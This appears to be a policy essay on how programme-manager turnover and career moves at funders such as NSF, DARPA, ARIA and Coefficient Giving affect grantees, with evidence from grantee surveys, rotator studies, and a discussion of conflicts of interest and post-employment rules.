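The evidence closest to an AI safety charity's situation comes from surveys of foundation grantees. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organisation, surveys grantees for the foundations that fund them. Its *Funder-Grantee Relationships* reports that at one foundation, grantees whose main contact had changed within six months rated the foundation significantly lower on most measures. It doesn't give the size of the difference, which could be statistically significant but small.

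In one survey of Hewlett Foundation grantees, about 20% reported a new main contact in the previous six months. The foundation thought these changes might partly explain its below-median rating for communicating its goals. With the foundation's eight-year terms, only about 6% of grantees would lose their contact in any six months if every officer served a full term and departures were evenly spread. Early departures, reassignments or several terms ending together could explain the difference. A grantee therefore can't use the length of an officer's term to predict how long they will work together.

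The best data in this field are again about who the manager is. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Working with Grantees* (2010) analysed 25,749 surveys from grantees of 175 foundations. Ratings often varied as much within a foundation as between foundations, and some foundations had both officers who ranked among the best in the dataset and officers who ranked among the worst. The strongest predictor of a good relationship was whether grantees thought the foundation's staff understood their organisation's goals and strategy. A new officer has to develop this understanding, which may be why ratings fall after a change of officer.

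The researchers then interviewed five highly rated officers, who had served between four and eight years. One, Nicole Gray, had been at Hewlett for eight years, the maximum the foundation now allows. But the report doesn't give the tenure of officers with poor ratings, so it can't show that experience made these five good at their jobs.

Grantees' experiences may also vary widely around an average fall in ratings. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Luck of the Draw* uses grantees' ratings to sort officers into mediocre, good and great. A grantee with a great officer will probably get a worse one next, while a grantee with a mediocre officer has a fair chance of getting a better one. Regular turnover spreads good and bad officers more evenly among grantees over time. A grantee that depends on a yearly renewal may still prefer keeping a mediocre officer who understands its work to risking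 a new one.

These surveys could also reflect reverse causation, since a foundation might give a grantee a new contact because the grantee was already unhappy. A change of strategy might also lose the foundation both staff and goodwill. Ratings also measure how grantees feel about the funder, and a grantee annoyed at having to explain its work again may still do the work just as well. To find out whether turnover harms the work, a foundation could follow the same grantees before and after scheduled departures, and compare their results with those of grantees whose officers stayed.

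### Who has most to lose

The surveys don't compare large grantees with small ones, but a small organisation with one main funder is probably more exposed to a change of manager. Suppose a research group spends $1.6 million a year, and a new manager takes six months longer than her predecessor would have to decide on its renewal. To keep paying everyone, the group needs $720,000 in reserve if the funder provides 90% of its budget, or $240,000 if the funder provides 30%. Without that reserve, researchers may leave before the decision, so a late approval could do almost as much damage as a refusal.

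A change of manager creates a different problem for research whose value is hard to document. A group that builds tests for AI models can point a new manager to the people who use them, but after two years a theorist may have only a better understanding of why a promising idea fails. The previous manager may know the reasoning from conversations, while her successor may find only a favourable opinion of the researcher in the file. The files for many of Coefficient's early technical grants may be like this.

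The Hewlett Foundation advises grantees to learn how their work fits its strategy, partly so that they can explain this to a new officer. This advice works less well for a researcher who is testing whether the strategy is mistaken. She could ask the outgoing manager to record what they have both learned and what would count as progress even if the experiments fail. Managers who know their grantees do not always fund them again, as Safeguarded AI's application teams found.

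Nick Randell, a program officer interviewed by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, would have the old and new officers monitor complicated grants together for about six months. They could also decide together on renewals due soon after the handover, so that a small group doesn't have to wait while the newcomer learns the job. The new manager should have a real say in those decisions, because she will have to deal with the results.

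## Where programme managers go when they leave

A departing programme manager takes what she knows about the funder to her next employer. The best evidence on what happens next comes from NSF, because nearly all its rotators return to their universities and it publishes the names of its grant recipients.

*Learning by Seconding* (Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, 2019) compared departments to which a rotator returned with similar departments that had none. It included only scientists who had won no NSF funding in the five years before the rotator left, and added up what each one won in the five years after she came back. In the strictest comparison, which covered 431 scientists matched on field, department size and citation record, a returning rotator was associated with an extra $138,000 for each colleague. Similar scientists without a rotator won about $69,000 on average, so the rotator's colleagues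 won roughly three times as much.

Three looser comparisons gave gains of $116,000, $110,000 and $93,000, the last against other departments in the same university. Colleagues gained more if they worked on topics similar to the rotator's or if she had been in the department for a long time. Most of the extra money came in the second and third years after her return, which is about how long it takes to write a proposal and get a decision.

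The length of the rotator's stay seems to matter a great deal. Her colleagues gained $245,000 if she had spent at least 16 months at NSF, but only about $18,000, too little to distinguish from chance, if she had spent less. NSF may have kept its best rotators for longer, so the extra months may not explain all of the difference. But permanent staff at NSF also seemed to learn more from rotators after the first year. Together, these results are a reason to avoid one-year appointments.

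Hoenen and Kolympiris (2020), in *The value of insiders as mentors*, looked at people in their first faculty jobs. They followed 210 new assistant professors in 64 departments with a returning rotator, and compared them with three other groups:

- 25 people who joined the same departments but did not overlap with the returned rotator, which allows for the quality of the department;
- 104 people who had the same PhD supervisors but took jobs in departments without a rotator, which allows for talent and training;
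- 60 people in similar departments at the same universities, which allows for help with grant writing and other university policies.

The new professors won $113,000 more than the first group in the first year after the rotator's return and $92,000 more in the second. Together, these gains equal nearly half of an average first NSF grant. The gains were smaller when the new professors were compared with people who had the same supervisors, so some of the apparent benefit probably came from differences between the individuals. There was no consistent gain after two years.

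The rotators' junior colleagues were 82% more likely to win a grant of over $50,000 in a given year, but only 18% more likely to win one of over $500,000, and no more likely to win one of over $1 million. Hoenen and Kolympiris conclude that rotators steer beginners towards safe, modest proposals. That may be good advice for someone who needs tenure, but it is surprising, given the finding that rotators chose more novel grants while at NSF.

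### Good advice or good connections

Rotators might teach their colleagues what NSF wants, or they might get them special treatment from friends who still work there. Interviews by Kolympiris et al. support the first possibility. Of ten colleagues with no earlier NSF funding, six said the rotator had given them valuable help. Five others who already had NSF grants said they hadn't needed it. One rotator said he asked unsuccessful applicants to show him their reviews so he could explain what the reviewers meant.

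Kolympiris and colleagues also tested for favouritism. If NSF had lowered its standards for rotators' colleagues, their grants should have produced weaker research, but their 2009 grants led to about as many papers and citations as other people's. The study also looked at rotators who moved to a new university after NSF. Their old colleagues' average funding stayed at about $108,000, while their new colleagues' funding rose from $55,000 to $102,000. This suggests that rotators weren't doing favours for old friends, but it can't rule out special treatment, because a rotator would bring her connections to the new department as well as her advice.

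A third test looked at colleagues who already had NSF grants, whom favouritism should also have helped. The researchers found no statistically significant gain for them, but nine scientists with $10 million or more in earlier grants distorted the estimate, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Hoenen and Kolympiris measured how helpful each rotator was by analysing the thanks she received in her PhD students' dissertations. Junior professors who worked with the most helpful tenth of rotators won about $1.14 million over five years, compared with $684,000 for those who worked with the others. Better connections seem unlikely to earn a rotator warmer thanks from students, so this favours teaching over connections as the explanation, although a generous supervisor may also work in a stronger department.

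The gains may fade because the rotator's knowledge goes out of date. New professors who arrived a year after her return won about $70,000 in their first year with her, compared with $124,000 to $130,000 for those who arrived earlier. But the gains could also fade because she loses connections. About a third of NSF's scientific staff were rotators themselves, so many of the people she knew there would have left within a year or two.

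It is also unclear how the colleagues got the extra money. Kolympiris et al. found no increase in the number of grants the colleagues won, and no sign that the grants were larger than NSF's usual ones. But the colleagues' total can't rise above the comparison group's unless they win more grants or larger ones than that group does.

Teaching still seems the more likely explanation, but even honest advice gives insiders an advantage. NSF's budget is limited, so a grant to one department leaves less for others. Hoenen and Kolympiris estimate that rotators' advice to junior colleagues accounts for about $49 million a year, or just over 1% of NSF's research grants. The studies show that universities benefit when their rotators return. They don't show that science benefits, because the 2009 grants were not clearly better or worse than others.

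This advantage could be larger in AI safety, where one funder provides so much of the money. A research group that hires a former Coefficient Giving manager learns how its most important funder thinks. Coefficient could reduce the advantage by publishing more of what she would tell her new colleagues, such as its usual reasons for rejecting a proposal. Some of NSF's rotators gave open seminars, but rotators more often helped people one at a time.

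### Some known careers

Similar studies of DARPA, ARIA or Coefficient don't seem to exist, so the evidence consists of individual careers. The table lists people who worked on AI at DARPA or Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy).

| Person | Work at the funder | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Fisher | DARPA programme manager, later office director | Chief executive of ARIA |
| David Gunning | DARPA programme manager, three times | Facebook's AI group |
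| Matt Turek | DARPA programme manager | Deputy director of a DARPA office |
| Hava Siegelmann | DARPA programme manager | University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| Joshua Elliott | DARPA programme manager | Renaissance Philanthropy, another funder |
| Daniel Dewey | Programme manager, Open Philanthropy | His own projects, with Open Philanthropy grants |
| Catherine Olsson | Programme manager, Open Philanthropy | Anthropic |
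| Nick Beckstead | Programme manager, Open Philanthropy | Head of FTX's charitable foundation |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder, who also handled large grants | Anthropic |
| Ajeya Cotra | Researcher, then programme manager | METR |
| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher | Anthropic |
| Julian Hazell | Programme manager, Coefficient | Astralis |

This list is unlikely to be representative, because well-known people announce their moves and join well-known organisations, while a manager who takes an ordinary job may leave no public record of the move. Three of the seven people in the table who left Coefficient went to an AI company, but the share among everyone who has left could be very different. A funder could provide a complete count by recording where every former manager works a year after leaving and publishing the totals.

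The table also mixes grantmaking with other work. Carlsmith wrote about the risk that advanced AI will seek power, and went to Anthropic to help shape the character of its model, Claude. He didn't run a grants programme, so his departure left no grantees without a contact, and he took less of their confidential information with him. Karnofsky is harder to classify because he led the organisation but also made technical grants when nobody else was in charge of them. Of the three people who went to Anthropic, only Olsson had been an ordinary programme manager.

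Fisher's career is the clearest case of one funder using what someone learned at another. But people can bring their old employer's interests as well as its methods. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) suggested that her appointment would raise questions about a shift towards defence research.

Cotra's move also seems a good use of her experience, because METR specialises in the kind of AI agent tests she had funded. The benefit of moving to an AI company is more debatable. Someone who knows which safety research is promising could improve the company's own work, but the company also gains inside knowledge of groups that may criticise it.

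Professors on loan to DARPA or NSF have a job to return to. Coefficient's managers generally have to find a new job, and the organisations they know best are the ones they have been funding. ARIA expects its directors to return to their fields. It is too early to say whether they will, though David Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

### Future employers and old friends

A manager who needs a job soon has a reason to favour organisations that might hire her. She could renew a grant she would otherwise have cut, or leave an unwelcome decision to her successor.

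Fixed terms make job-hunting by serving managers predictable, but don't always make it more common. If everyone looks for work during their last six months in the post, the search takes up 17% of a three-year term, 10% of a five-year term and 6% of an eight-year term. If managers in open-ended posts stay four years on average, the figure for them is 12.5%, which is higher than for a five-year term. A known end date also lets the funder reassign sensitive renewals before the search begins, while a manager in an open-ended post may keep her search secret until she resigns.

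The calculation leaves out the subtler temptation for a fixed-term manager to please possible employers throughout her time in the job. A permanent manager has less need to please them, although she may still want the option of working for them later.

A permanent programme manager has more time to form friendships with grantees, but in a small field she may have those friendships before she makes any grants. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and that the two men lived in the same house. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025. The disclosure let outsiders take these ties into account. A term limit for Karnofsky would have done little about them, because they came from a shared social circle rather than long service as a grantmaker.

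Leaving also creates a conflict of interest for the managers who remain. When Dewey applied to Open Philanthropy, his former employer, for funding, its staff had to judge someone they knew well. Knowing him gave them unusually good information about his abilities, but it could also have made it hard to turn him down.

### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

In September 2026 ARIA's founding chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic and tried to stay on as chair. He was not a programme manager. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how the agency and its sponsoring ministry work together, people with technical expertise decide which projects to fund, while the chair leads the board and appoints chief executives after the first. His case is still useful because it tested whether someone employed by an AI company can keep working for a public funder if he stays out of decisions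 that concern the company.

Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to take the job, according to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald, answering questions from Parliament (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed that he could remain chair if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and kept ARIA's information from being used to the company's advantage. The public heard about the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of Parliament's science committee, called the overlap a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford decided to resign on 6 September.

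ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic and other AI providers, with which it held commercial licences, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in its discussions with ARIA about the licence and could not see them, and nobody accused him of wrongdoing.

The government asked ARIA's chair to stay until 6 November and tightened the conditions. He had to withdraw from any decision that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during those two months, and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. The ban protected ARIA's reputation, but the agency gave up possible research opportunities because of its chair's other job.

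These conditions were workable for a chair because ARIA also funds work on plants, climate and the brain. They would leave the director of an AI safety programme with very little to do, since almost every decision could affect the AI companies, so she would have to give up the post as soon as she accepted a job at one of them.

McDonald gives the date when officials learned of Clifford's plans but not the earlier date when he and Anthropic began talking. That earlier date matters more for a programme manager, because her judgement could change after the first serious conversation about a job, weeks or months before she accepts it.

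### The rules

US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. The rule covers DARPA's managers, including professors on loan. After leaving, a manager may never represent another organisation before the government on a specific contract or grant that she worked on personally. She can usually still work for that organisation, although a separate rule may stop someone who managed a contract worth over $10 million from accepting pay from that contractor for a year.

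The same law covers NSF's rotators, and NSF adds its own rules. Kolympiris and colleagues explain that rotators can't apply for NSF grants or handle proposals from recent collaborators while they work there. For a year after they leave, someone else has to deal with the agency on their proposals. They are still allowed to advise colleagues, so these restrictions don't prevent the advantage that the two studies measured.

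ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) requires everyone who works with the agency to disclose conflicts that exist or are reasonably likely to arise, and ARIA's guidance tells them to consider interests they "might soon hold". A director who is discussing a job with a grantee should therefore tell ARIA before she has an offer. The agency then draws up a plan for managing the conflict. She may have to withdraw from a decision, or a colleague without a conflict may observe how she makes it and confirm that she followed the proper process. The second option keeps her expertise available, but it works only if the colleague knows enough to notice a biased technical judgement.

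ARIA's duty to disclose applies while a person works with the agency. Its framework agreement requires board members to follow rules on business appointments when they take jobs afterwards. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) apply to ministers and Crown servants, including civil servants. It isn't clear that they cover ARIA's programme directors, because the agency is outside the civil service.

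A private funder such as Coefficient can set its own rules on waiting periods. A year's ban on joining any grantee would exclude a former manager from much of AI safety and discourage researchers from taking the job. It would also keep her knowledge from the people who could use it best. A narrower ban could cover only organisations whose grants she had recommended in the previous six months, and the funder could pay her while she waited. If she recommends $30 million in grants a year, six months' salary would add little to the total cost.

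Disclosure is even less burdensome, but a manager will be reluctant to reveal that she is looking for work if it could damage her position. She has less to lose under a fixed term, because everyone already knows that she will leave. With open-ended posts, the funder would have to promise that a manager won't be passed over for promotion or taken off her most interesting grants because she told her supervisor about a possible job, except for grants to the organisation that might hire her.
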